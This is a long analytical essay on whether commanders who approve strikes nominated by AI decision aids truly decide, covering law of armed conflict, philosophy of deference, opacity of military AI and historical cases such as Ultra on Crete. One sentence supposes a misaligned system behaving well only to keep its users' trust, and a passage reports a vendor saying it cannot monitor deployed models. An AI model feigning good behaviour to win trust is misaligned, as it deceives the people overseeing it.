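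Kwik proposes a more dependable arrangement in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024). Programmers, reviewers and commanders would agree on an "Intended Operational Environment", and commanders could rely on the reviewers' legal assessment as long as they stayed inside it. One of his examples is low- to medium-density towns and suburbs, against regular forces, in daytime and without extreme weather. He designed this for autonomous weapons, but it would also suit a decision aid. The warehouse on the edge of town would fit the example, but the footage of lorries would fall outside it because it was taken after dark. The commander could see this within seconds, without knowing anything about how the classifier works.

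### Lawfulness, guilt and decision

The trials of Rendulic and Galić were about criminal guilt. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes using law to judge conduct in court from using it to guide forces while they fight. An attack can be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a crime, and neither a finding of unlawfulness nor a finding of guilt establishes whether the commander made a decision.

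Suppose the building is a flour depot. The commander watched the footage and asked about bakeries, but a normally reliable officer gave her a wrong answer. Her mistake was reasonable, so the attack was probably lawful and she is not guilty of a crime. She also made a decision, although it was the wrong one. Now suppose the building is a munitions store. Her staff checked it thoroughly with a second drone and an informant, but she signed without reading their work. Article 57 covers planners as well as those who decide, so the staff's checks may satisfy it. The strike would then be lawful even though she only ratified the nomination.

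If the footage was available and nobody looked at it, the force probably breached the duty to verify, arguably even if the building turns out to be full of shells, because guessing correctly is not verification. The commander's criminal guilt would be harder to establish. As Kwik and Van Engers explain, the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew the violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that the system has a 30% error rate near towns falls well short of that. In Galić the tribunal accepted recklessness but not negligence, so a commander who knew the error rate and struck anyway would be in more danger of conviction under that standard. One who had never asked about the error rate might have a better defence, which gives commanders an incentive not to ask. Her superiors could still discipline her.

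A commander can also be guilty because she made the decision knowingly. If she recognises that the target is a bakery and strikes it anyway, she may be guilty even though she understands the case better than anyone else in the headquarters.

The open-country warehouse is harder to classify. Suppose her screen shows no evidence, no drone is in range and she approves because of the aid's good record there. She has done everything feasible to verify the target, and if her reliance was reasonable the strike may be lawful. A court would be unlikely to convict her even if the label was wrong. But the legal tests concern what she could find out and whether her belief was reasonable, so she could pass them without judging for herself what is in the building.

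## Philosophical arguments over understanding and deference

A strike can be lawful even if the commander accepted the AI aid's identification of the target on trust. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who defers in this way has made a decision, and about whether such deference is legitimate. An argument can succeed on one question and fail on the other.

### Three judgements in one approval

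Suppose the second nomination on the commander's list is a rocket launcher parked beside a farmhouse in open country. To approve the strike, she has to accept three statements:

- That is a launcher.
- The expected civilian harm is two deaths.
- The harm is acceptable.

The statement about the launcher is factual, and someone can check it against the wreckage. The estimate of harm is also factual, but it averages over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. An average of two deaths could mean that two people are almost certainly in the farmhouse, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that twenty people are sheltering in its cellar. A commander who sees only the average can't tell these risks apart, though she might accept the first and refuse the second. The statement that the harm is acceptable is a moral judgement.

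Wood and colleagues distinguish between aids that process intelligence, which take over analytical work, and aids that nominate targets, which may let people hand over the decision about who lives or dies. The same software can do both, so dividing the approval into parts is more useful than sorting the software into types. The commander may be entitled to defer on some of the three statements but not on others.

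### Arguments for requiring understanding

One argument starts from what a decision is:

1. To decide is to act for reasons one grasps.
2. A commander who doesn't know why the aid nominated the launcher doesn't grasp the reasons for the nomination.
3. So when she approves the nomination, she does not decide.

This conclusion is hasty, because the reasons for the nomination differ from the reasons for the strike. The reason to strike is that a launcher beside the farmhouse can fire on the commander's troops. She understands this even if she doesn't understand how the source that told her about the launcher works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they still had a reason to prescribe it.

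The argument is stronger against rankings. If she strikes the six targets in the order the aid lists them, her only reason for the order may be that the aid produced it. The argument is also stronger when events move too fast for judgement. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines a ship's defence gun that must engage 1,000 targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot and may have decided to let the gun fire, but she makes no decision about any particular target. Simpson doubts that anyone could fairly hold her liable for a mistaken shot.

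Another argument concerns what the commander owes other people after the strike:

1. A person who kills must be able to answer for it with reasons.
2. "The system recommended it" is not a reason that a victim's family should have to accept.
3. So she must understand why the system recommended it.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that powerful institutions owe explanations to people who cannot avoid dealing with them, although she does not write about war. Without explanations, she argues, people can't follow the rules, contest mistakes or have an informed say in what the rules should be. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs because of a scoring model that nobody could explain to them.

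Yet Vredenburgh's account also contains a good reply to the argument. She distinguishes between the motives someone acted on, the causes of an outcome, and the reasons in favour of an action. She holds that accountability does not usually require knowing the motives behind a particular decision, because knowing the general rule and the reasons for it is often enough. An Australian algorithm for detecting welfare fraud spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew the rule could see the flaw without knowing how the algorithm had processed a particular file. Similarly, an investigator who learned that the commander's aid gives great weight to night deliveries could see why it might mistake a bakery for a munitions store. *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that people usually have no right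 to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

War also removes most of the uses Vredenburgh has in mind. The family in the farmhouse can't adapt to secret targeting rules or appeal before the strike. They can still demand an account afterwards, and the commander would then have to say why destroying a launcher was worth the risk to them. She could do this without knowing anything about the classifier, but not if she had also relied on the aid to judge whether the harm was acceptable.

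Philosophers call accepting a moral claim on someone else's word relying on moral testimony. Alison Hills describes a woman who enjoys eating meat, wonders whether it is wrong, and believes a trustworthy friend who tells her that it is. The friend may be right, but the woman still can't explain what makes eating meat wrong or work out what follows for a different case. Applied to the commander, the argument is:

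1. A person who makes a grave moral choice should grasp what makes it right.
2. Accepting a moral verdict on trust does not give her that grasp.
3. So the commander should not defer on whether the harm is acceptable, even if she may defer on the facts.

David Enoch defends moral deference on the grounds that other people bear the risk of a wrong judgement. If a person knows that someone else judges better but insists on her own judgement, she exposes others to extra danger for the sake of her own moral achievement. The family in the farmhouse would surely prefer a correct verdict to a wrong one that the commander had thought through herself.

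Enoch's reply requires an adviser with a known record of better moral judgement, and it is hard to see how a decision aid could establish such a record. Investigators can find the remains of a launcher, but no physical evidence shows that the harm was acceptable. Testers could measure how often the aid's verdicts match those of experienced officers, but the commander would then in effect be deferring to those officers. She would do better to ask one of them, who could give her reasons. Enoch may be right that moral deference is sometimes legitimate, but this gives little support for deferring to software on moral questions.

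### Arguments that reliance is enough

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when people should follow an authority instead of acting on their own assessment. His answer was that an authority is normally legitimate if its subjects would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by weighing those reasons themselves. Raz was writing about human authorities such as governments, but his test can be applied to a decision aid:

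1. The commander has reasons to destroy launchers and reasons to spare civilians.
2. In some conditions she would comply better with those reasons by accepting the aid's labels than by relying on her own.
3. So in those conditions she should accept the aid's labels.

Raz thought an authority's directive should replace the subject's own assessment rather than count as one more consideration. A subject who overrules a better judge whenever she disagrees loses the benefit of that person's judgment.

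Whether the commander meets this test depends on the conditions. Suppose that when she checks nominations herself, she rejects three-quarters of the wrong ones but also a tenth of the right ones. In open country, she would reject three of the aid's four wrong nominations, but also about 16 real military targets. Near towns, she would reject nine of its 12 wrong nominations and only about three real targets. If both kinds of mistake count equally, Raz's test supports deferring to the aid in open country and using her own judgement near towns.

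But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If striking a flour depot is more than about five times as bad as missing a munitions store, she should check the nominations in open country too. So the case for deferring on facts depends partly on a moral judgement about how bad each mistake is, which can't be settled by the aid's record. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Killing may be one of those matters, although the people at risk might disagree.

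The philosopher Alex London draws on medicine to argue for accuracy over explanation:

1. Where people understand causes poorly, tested results are a better guide than explanations.
2. People understand the causes at work in much of medicine poorly.
3. So doctors should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one merely because it is explainable.

London contrasts medicine with bridge-building, where engineers understand causes well enough that their explanations are a good sign of a sound decision. In medicine, treatments based on plausible explanations have done great harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy, believing that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. But lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, although nobody is sure why it works.

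London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. The researchers who reported the case preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues instead that testers should validate a system for the exact decision it will inform, and that users should restrict it to that decision.

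Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. They think this preference alone gives designers a reason to favour interpretability. A more serious problem for a commander is that war offers fewer tested results than medicine. Hospitals can run controlled trials and follow up their patients, whereas armies often don't find out what was in a building. An enemy who works out what the aid detects can also change its behaviour within days.

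Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who also write about medicine, defend a theory of knowledge that fits London's approach. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A person has good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, even if she can't see how the process works.
2. Some opaque algorithms are processes of this kind.
3. So a doctor can have good grounds for believing an opaque algorithm's result.

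Evidence for the second premise can come from validation, robustness tests, expert judgement and a history of successful use.

A common objection to such theories is that a process's reliability depends on the class of cases considered, and every case belongs to many classes. The warehouse is one of all the aid's nominations, but it is also one of those near towns, where the aid's record is much worse. It also belongs to a smaller class of buildings where lorries arrive after dark, for which nobody may have calculated the aid's reliability. To choose the right class, the commander needs to know something about the building and the evidence. Knowing the evidence is therefore more important for her than knowing the aid's mechanism.

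Durán and Jongsma also limit their conclusion. They hold that good grounds for believing a result are not enough to justify acting on it, so the doctor still has to deliberate about what to do. Similarly, in a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling where they act autonomously, but does not find it compelling against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability.

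John Zerilli and colleagues accuse people who demand transparency from AI of applying a double standard:

1. Human reasoning is often opaque, and people accept human advice anyway.
2. Opacity is no worse in a machine than in a person.
3. So a commander should not demand more transparency from an aid than from a human adviser.

The premise about human reasoning is hard to deny. People often rationalise their choices afterwards, and commanders have long relied on agents and codebreakers whose methods they could not inspect. But human advisers differ from machines in other ways. The commander can ask her intelligence officer whether he considered the bakery, and his answer puts his reputation at stake. She also knows roughly what mistakes people make. His blind spots may affect one headquarters, while a flaw in a widely used model can affect every headquarters that uses it at once. A misaligned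 system might also behave well only to keep its users' trust, although human agents have done that too.

Automation bias is another reason to treat machines differently. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) cites a 2021 book in which Zerilli and his co-authors argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. But this doesn't show that a commander must understand the AI's mechanism.

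Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, applies the case for reliance to soldiers:

1. To use a system responsibly, soldiers need to know when it will work well and when it won't.
2. Long familiarity with a particular system teaches them this better than explanations do.
3. So explainability is valuable mainly to designers and troubleshooters, and much less to soldiers in combat.

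Wood compares such soldiers to dog handlers. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, who sniffs differently when there might be food than when he knows there is food and wants to reach it first. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general but would probably predict Buddy's behaviour less well. Wood also warns that explanations can mislead. He cites an image classifier whose heatmaps highlighted nearly the same parts of a dog's picture as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and for the label "transverse flute". He fears that forces will treat explainability as a formality and give soldiers systems they barely know.

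This is a better argument against relying on explanations than against requiring understanding. When Buddy sniffs, Wood usually knows why, and he says that the reason affects what he must do next. He has gained something close to case-level understanding by living with the dog. He can also see the street for himself, while the commander may see the farmhouse only through the aid. She would also have to learn how the aid behaves again whenever the vendor replaced the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends explanations that only approximate how a black box works, arguing that they can improve clinicians' functional understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Only experiments can show whether the same is true of commanders.

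Simpson draws a more radical conclusion from a game of Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program developed by DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that shocked the commentators. The program put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and later commentary suggested that it had won the game. Simpson expects decision aids to recommend plans with the same "unpredictable brilliance", such as sending a tank where an army would normally send infantry. He argues:

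1. A commander must pursue her objectives while minimising the risk to her own personnel and to civilians.
2. An aid's plan will sometimes do this better than hers, even if she can't see why.
3. When her military knows that the plan is better, she has a duty to comply with it.

Simpson contrasts the commander with a patient, who may choose a worse treatment because she understands the reasons for it. The patient takes that risk for herself, but the commander would impose it on other people.

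The weak point is the condition that her military knows the plan is better. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times under fixed rules, and no army can rehearse a war that way. Simpson himself points out that training cannot reproduce an actual enemy, who keeps adapting. If a plan makes no sense to the commander, she may be unable to tell whether it is excellent or a mistake.

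Even if Simpson is right about the duty to defer, a commander who complies hasn't necessarily made a decision. He questions how far she is the decision-maker, and he shifts most of the responsibility to the people who authorised the system. In his view, she no longer deserves praise or blame. So deference could be legitimate, or even obligatory, and her approval could still be a ratification rather than a decision. People who think warranted reliance is enough for a decision need a further argument to rule this out.

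### Explaining decisions instead of devices

Scott Robbins, one of Wood's co-authors on *Stop Saying "AI"*, argues that the debate often asks for explanations of the wrong thing:

1. The need for an explanation comes from the harm that a decision may do and the context in which someone makes it.
2. The same kind of device can contribute to harmless decisions and to deadly ones.
3. So the requirement to explain attaches to decisions, not to devices.

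On this view, an opaque classifier may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but a strike needs an explanation, whether the target nomination came from a neural network or a sergeant.

Robbins also argues that an explanation of an AI output is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, he says, they could write those considerations into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning.

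The catch seems too strong. An officer may know that a launch tube is good evidence of a launcher, and that the colour of the farmhouse is not, without being able to write a program that recognises launch tubes in blurred footage. She could still use an explanation to reject a label based on the farmhouse's colour. This objection doesn't undermine Robbins's main point, but that point leaves open how much of the explanation the commander must understand herself. A force's analysts, engineers and lawyers could explain a strike by combining what they know.

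### Judging the whole arrangement

Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a standard for some outputs but not for others. His argument is roughly this:

1. Reliability is a good ground for trust where someone can check whether outputs are correct.
2. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan or an assessment of enemy intent is correct, and people may still disagree about it afterwards.
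3. So commanders need another standard for such outputs.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have an objectively correct answer, and mysteries, which don't. Identifying a launcher is a puzzle, while working out what the enemy intends to do with it, and how to respond, is a mystery. The best available plan may fail, and a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment. He asks whether it presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, generates plausible explanations that can guide action, and learns from feedback. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, illustrates this with software that flags an odd dispersion of armoured vehicles in a valley. The staff suspect a feint or an attempt to protect valuable assets such as air defences,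 so they have the software search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. Nobody relies on the output alone or needs to know exactly how the software calculated it.

Pfaff probably draws the line between checkable and uncheckable outputs in the wrong place. If a system forecasts that lorries will leave a warehouse overnight, the commander can find out by morning whether they did. A force that counted the dead could also compare its estimates of civilian harm with the actual numbers over many strikes. Reliability can therefore be a standard for many forecasts, though not for a plan that will be used only once.

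More seriously, fit emerges over repeated cycles, but each strike is irreversible. Pfaff remarks that predators need to catch only enough of their prey to survive. Unlike a failed hunt, which leaves the predator hungry, a mistaken strike may kill a family. It is also unclear who decides in such an arrangement. If one officer has studied the footage and another knows the aid's weaknesses, the headquarters as a whole may understand the case well, but the commander could still approve the strike without adding any judgement of her own.

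### What each view would let the commander accept

The entries below apply these positions to the launcher beside the farmhouse. Some extend a view to a case its author did not discuss.

| View | "That is a launcher" | "The expected harm is two deaths" | "The harm is acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision requires case-level understanding | No deference | No deference | No deference |
| Hills | May defer | May defer | No deference |
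| Durán and Jongsma | May defer if the aid is reliable for such cases | May defer if the estimates are reliable | Must deliberate |
| Simpson | May defer | May defer | Must comply if the whole plan is known to be better |
| Pfaff | May defer if the aid is reliable | May use it as a hypothesis to test | A human must judge |

Most of these views reserve the moral judgement for the commander and disagree mainly about the factual judgements. If she accepts the aid's label but judges the harm herself, she has ratified the label but decided on the strike, because her own judgement could still have led her to refuse it.

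But she can't judge the harm properly if she takes the label as certain. If the aid is right 97.5% of the time, two expected deaths per strike works out to about 2.1 for each launcher destroyed. At 70%, it is about 2.9. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate of two deaths assumes that the target is a launcher. If it is a farm lorry with people asleep in the cab, the estimate omits them. To defer on the label and still decide whether the harm is acceptable, she needs to know how often such labels are wrong and what the aid tends to mistake for a launcher.

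## Why military AI is opaque: secrecy, vendors and complexity

A decision aid is opaque when its user can't learn how it produced an output, whatever the cause. A commander may also be unable to find out how often the aid is wrong or what it tends to mistake for a target. The cause determines who, if anyone, could tell her. A government or a company may be keeping the information secret, or the aid may be too complex to explain briefly.

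Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* draws a similar distinction for systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. It identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself and the scale at which it runs. For military AI, it helps to separate state secrecy from corporate secrecy, because a security clearance doesn't give access to a company's files.

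Technical illiteracy is also a problem. Many officials admitted to staff of a US national commission on AI that they didn't understand basic AI concepts, according to *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks published by the Miller Center. Training can fix that, but even a commander with a doctorate in machine learning would see only a label and a score on her screen.

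Deeks calls the combination of secrecy and AI a "double black box" (*The Double Black Box*, Just Security). The outer box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from view, and the inner box is AI whose users can't see why it made a recommendation. She worries mainly that Congress, the courts and inspectors general will be unable to check the executive. A commander is in a different position because she is already at least partly inside the outer box, but Deeks adds that even the people who make the decisions can't fully understand how they come about.

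Officials can also use secrecy and the algorithm's opacity as excuses for each other. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports Deeks's argument that the executive may avoid justifying a decision both because it is classified and because nobody can explain the algorithm. When an official calls a system a black box, it is therefore worth asking whether he means that it is classified or that its algorithm cannot be explained.

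### Classification

Armed forces classify how they intercept radio calls, what their sensors can see and where their systems fail. They have good reason to hide the failures because, as *Through a Glass, Darkly* points out, openness about how a system works can show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with it. An enemy who learned that the aid treats night deliveries as a sign of munitions could send empty lorries to a school at night. Yet the commander needs to know the same thing before she trusts the label. The limits of the aid's reliability are worth keeping secret from the enemy, and the force has to decide how many of its own officers may see them.

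Outsiders learn very little about how militaries use AI. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Israel has said little about how its targeting systems in Gaza work, but denies that they select targets without human involvement. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to contractors, and the public generally can't read the government's contracts with them. According to Deeks, observers may not even be able to tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a particular drone strike.

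Somebody inside knows most of these things. The agency that intercepted the calls knows how it did so, and the testers know the error rates they measured. A clearance would let the commander see this, but often she needs only a summary. The agency could tell her that all three calls came from the same man without revealing how it listens to him. Commanders have long had to work from such summaries when the intelligence came from secret human sources.

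Access doesn't guarantee understanding, though. Deeks gives an example that didn't involve machine learning. Staff in the office of the US Director of National Intelligence presumably had all the clearances they needed, but they misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises such surveillance.

Classification can also keep information from the vendor. Anthropic, the US developer of the language model Claude, says that the Department of War and other national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. In April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that it cannot monitor its models or shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon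 had designated it a supply chain risk and accused it of interfering in how the military uses its technology. But the claim is plausible for a model running on a classified network.

If the claim is right, nobody who knows how the model learned can see where it fails. An officer who noticed that the aid kept confusing bakeries with munitions stores might not be able to lawfully send the examples to anyone at the company. The Pentagon can test models before it deploys them, according to the filing, but testers find only the failures they think to look for.

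### Vendor secrecy

A vendor may withhold its training data and the design of its model from everyone in the force, including the testers and lawyers. The US Army once tried to obtain some of this information. It proposed an "AI bill of materials", modelled on the lists of components that already exist for ordinary software. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), a security firm's reply to the Army, sets out what the proposal covered:

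- the software components used to build and validate the model
- the model's architecture, training data, intended use and hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training
- where the training data came from and what had happened to it since

Companies feared that an AI bill of materials would expose their intellectual property. Young Bang, the Army acquisition official behind the idea, insisted that the Army only wanted to manage cyber risks. But he conceded to AFCEA, a defence technology association, that a detailed enough list could contain the information needed to reverse-engineer an algorithm. In April 2024, amid what Breaking Defense called an industry outcry, the Army dropped the plan and chose a "summary card" instead. Bang compared it to a baseball card, with statistics about the algorithm and its intended use, according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI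 bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024).

The card might be the more useful document for the commander. A statement of intended use and a few honest error rates would help her judge when the system is likely to be reliable, and she has no use for hyperparameters with ten minutes to go. The loss fell on those who would have checked the card. A tester with the full list might discover that the training images included no bakeries, which the card's reassuring accuracy figure would not reveal. Although the Army has retreated from the bill of materials, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) says that discussion of the idea has accelerated in the past few years among government agencies, standards bodies and security specialists.

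Sometimes one vendor's product contains another's. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform with security clearance up to "secret", according to Scientific American. A unit that uses Claude this way depends on two companies but may have a contract with only one. If the unit asked Palantir what data Claude was trained on, Palantir could presumably pass on only what Anthropic had told it.

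Some of what vendors withhold is simple. Deeks argues that engineers build values into an algorithm when they choose which outcomes it should prioritise. In the commander's decision aid, the trade-off between military value and risk to civilians might be a single number in a settings file. If so, the vendor could easily display it on her screen, however complex the neural network is. She can't see it because nobody required the vendor to show it.

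Deeks includes technology companies among the actors who might check the government's use of AI, but warns that they might misrepresent how reliable their systems are or "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". Patel (2025) quotes this warning in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and is more pessimistic. She doubts that companies that press the government to adopt AI, and warn against regulating it, will do much to restrain the government's use of it.

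The usual remedy is the contract, but a contract can grant rights over information without obliging anyone to hand it over. An older US Department of Defense brochure, *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, explains that the standard procurement clauses don't require contractors to deliver technical data or software, so officials must write specific delivery requirements into each contract. It warns that "mere access" may not be enough, and suggests that officials who are unsure what they will need negotiate a priced option to get it later. Officials have to settle these terms before the force depends on the product, because afterwards the vendor can set the price.

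Even under a good contract, a vendor can't deliver records it never kept, and it may not have recorded where all its training images came from.

### The September 2026 instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, contains the newest American rules on software records and data rights. It requires software teams to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The requirement appears in a passage on AI in software development, so it mainly covers the tools programmers use. For example, if a coding assistant wrote part of the map display on the commander's screen, the record should name the assistant and its version.

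The instruction is less clear about whether the record must also list the images used to train the classifier. One could argue that it must, because developers "generate" a classifier from a dataset, and the instruction mentions the traceability of "AI-driven components" as a purpose. But an office could defend a narrower reading that leaves the images out.

The instruction also requires enough intellectual property and data rights for long-term "operation, maintenance, modification, and cybersecurity", but that list doesn't include explaining a strike. An official might still argue that nobody can safely modify a classifier without its training data. The instruction is weaker for software that the department rents as an online service, where contracts only "should" include government data rights and incident reporting.

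Another provision could help the commander more, because it requires the department's components to define measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. This could produce the separate error rates for towns and open country that she needs, if someone chose benchmarks that distinguish the two. But the instruction doesn't require anyone to show her the results or explain a particular output. It also exempts research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use, and components can request exceptions.

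### Complexity

Suppose clearances and contracts have given an engineer full access to the footage, the training images and the classifier, which is a large neural network. He can now follow exactly how the classifier arrived at the score of 0.91.

1. The computer turns each frame of footage into a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point.
2. It multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It repeats this with different weights until it has thousands of sums.
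3. It applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights.
4. After many layers it reaches one number for each possible label and converts these into scores. "Munitions store" gets 0.91.

The engineer could print out every multiplication the aid performed to reach its answer. The printout would be accurate and complete, but it might run to billions of lines, and none of them would refer to lorries. Training set the network's internal numbers, called weights, and nobody gave them meanings. One weight usually affects how the network responds to many kinds of object, and the network's response to lorries usually depends on a great many weights. Deeks writes that even programmers generally can't access an algorithm's internal processes, but for a network like this one it would be more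 accurate to say that they can access all of those processes but can't summarise them.

A summary is difficult because pieces of evidence affect one another. Imagine a much simpler classifier that considers only two things:

| Evidence | Score for "munitions store" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Lorries at night only | 0.20 |
| Warm roof only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.91 |

The lorries' contribution to the 0.91 score depends on the order in which the evidence is added. They add 0.10 if they come first and 0.71 if they come after the warm roof. The average is 0.405, from which a commander might conclude that the lorries alone would bring the score to about 0.5, when they would actually bring it to 0.20. The commander would do better to read the whole table, which has only four rows. With twenty pieces of evidence, however, the table would have more than a million rows, and a frame of drone footage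 contains far more than twenty points. A short list of reasons may be accurate if the network happens to behave simply in a particular case, but nothing in the way it learned guarantees that it will.

Engineers can train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network's outputs. *Through a Glass, Darkly* notes that such models are only approximations, and that some scholars call what they provide "ersatz understanding". The tree's output might match the network's for nearly every building but differ for this warehouse. A language model's written reasons don't avoid the problem, because they are only more output from the model.

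Deeks reports that the US Department of Defense uses computer vision to pick out threatening activities, and ultimately potential targets, from thousands of hours of drone footage. Even an analyst cleared to watch all the footage wouldn't know why the software had flagged a particular minute.

No clearance or contract would remove the barrier of complexity, because the vendor doesn't have a short list of reasons for the output either. Research might reduce it. Researchers can already find patterns inside some networks that correspond to recognisable things, but they are still a long way from a complete, readable account of a single output. A force could also choose a simpler model, though it might make more errors. Some of the information on the commander's screen may be easier to explain. If rule-based software produced the estimate of civilian harm, for example, somebody could explain it,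 and it would be opaque only because the vendor or the state withheld the explanation.

### Which gaps other people can fill

The commander can't see where the three radio calls came from, what data the vendor used to train the classifier, or how the network turned the footage into a score. Other people can make up for much of what the commander can't see.

Her intelligence officer may be able to find out within ten minutes whether the speaker mentioned ammunition and whether one person made all three calls, but only if someone has arranged his access beforehand.

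Nobody can search the training data in ten minutes, but a tester could have done so months earlier. If the tester had found no bakeries among the images, he could have added a one-line warning that the classifier had not been trained to tell food depots from munitions stores. The commander would find that warning more useful than the images.

The computation is harder to examine, but an engineer could learn something about it by experiment. He could mask the lorries in the footage and run the classifier again. If the score fell from 0.91 to 0.20, the commander would know that the label depended on the lorries, and she could ask who else in the town receives deliveries at night. The engineer wouldn't need to understand the weights, but he would need a copy of the model and permission to run it. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could run the same experiment if somebody had kept the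 version used in the strike. If the vendor had replaced the model and deleted that version, nobody could ever test what the label had depended on.

Nobody can give the commander a short and complete account of why the network produced 0.91 if no such account exists. If commanders had to understand the whole mechanism for their approval to count as a decision, none could decide on the basis of a large neural network's nomination, and the requirement would amount to a ban on such aids. They could more easily meet a requirement to know the evidence and the main ways the aid fails, because people in their own force or at the vendor could supply most of that information. When a commander doesn't have it, that is usually because someone classified it too broadly, left it out of the contract or designed a screen without room for it.

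## Historical cases of commanders relying on what they could not inspect

Commanders relied on sources they couldn't inspect long before they had software. According to the double-standard argument, this is a reason not to demand more of an AI aid. The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. In 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower relied on a weather forecast that he couldn't have made himself, and it served him well. American submarine captains relied on a torpedo with a detonator so secret that they knew little about it, and it failed them for nearly two years. The outcomes differed largely because of what each commander could ask and check.

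### Ultra and the defence of Crete

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from German radio messages decrypted by codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Officers in a building there called Hut 3 translated and assessed the messages, then sent summaries to commanders. A commander couldn't repeat any of this work and usually didn't see the original messages.

Major-General Bernard Freyberg took command of the Allied force on Crete on 30 April 1941. According to Lenihan's *The Battle of Crete 1941* (2016), General Archibald Wavell, his superior in Cairo, told him that day what Ultra was and warned him not to act on it without another source. On 13 May Freyberg received a long summary of the German plan, in which parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion and more troops would follow by air and sea.

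The Germans attacked on 20 May. During the first night, the New Zealand battalion at Maleme withdrew from the hill above the airfield because its commander wrongly believed he had lost two companies. German transport aircraft landed reinforcements at the airfield the next day, and within two weeks the Allies had lost Crete. The Germans captured about 11,400 Allied troops, according to Horner's *Britain and the Campaigns in Greece and Crete in 1941*.

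The summary was right about the airfields but wrong about much else. It predicted an invading force of 30,000 to 35,000 men, with 10,000 coming by sea. About 22,000 landed, and only two battalions set out by sea. Lenihan shows that the summary mixed decrypted orders with British guesses without making clear which were which. A reader who knew that the decrypts were authentic could easily have trusted the guesses just as much.

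Freyberg couldn't easily find out which statements were guesses. He had orders not to discuss the material with anyone else on Crete. A staff officer who flew in from Cairo on 11 May could answer questions, but he left before the summary arrived, and the people who wrote it were in England. Ultra was also so new that Freyberg had little track record to judge it by. Ralph Bennett, who wrote some of the signals to Crete, later recalled that commanders unused to such reliable intelligence "distrusted it and did not know how to use it" (quoted by Lenihan).

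Historians disagree about why Freyberg put so few troops at Maleme airfield. Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, counts 620 New Zealanders in its immediate defence, out of 7,702 in the sector. Antony Beevor argues that Freyberg misread the intelligence and expected the main assault from the sea. Freyberg's son Paul disputed this in *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to The Spectator. He wrote that his father understood the intelligence and asked to move troops from the beaches to the airfields, but Wavell refused because the information came only from Ultra. According to the letter, the authorities in London would sooner have lost Crete than risk exposing Ultra.

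Freyberg's son is not a neutral witness, but Horner also reports that Freyberg had orders not to move his troops in a way that would reveal what he knew. If the son is right, understanding the intelligence better would not have helped Freyberg, because he wasn't free to act on it. Understanding a source contributes to a commander's decision only if the commander is allowed to act differently as a result.

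On the second day Freyberg received a signal that mentioned both an air landing to attack the town of Canea and a landing from small ships. Some British historians think he misread it as warning of a major seaborne attack and fatally delayed the counter-attack at Maleme. A short conversation with the signal's author might have clarified its meaning. Ian McGibbon, a New Zealand government historian, calls this explanation of the failure "too simplistic" in NZHistory's *The Controversies*. The counter-attack had only two battalions, and fresh German troops had already landed, so it might have failed even if it had started on time.

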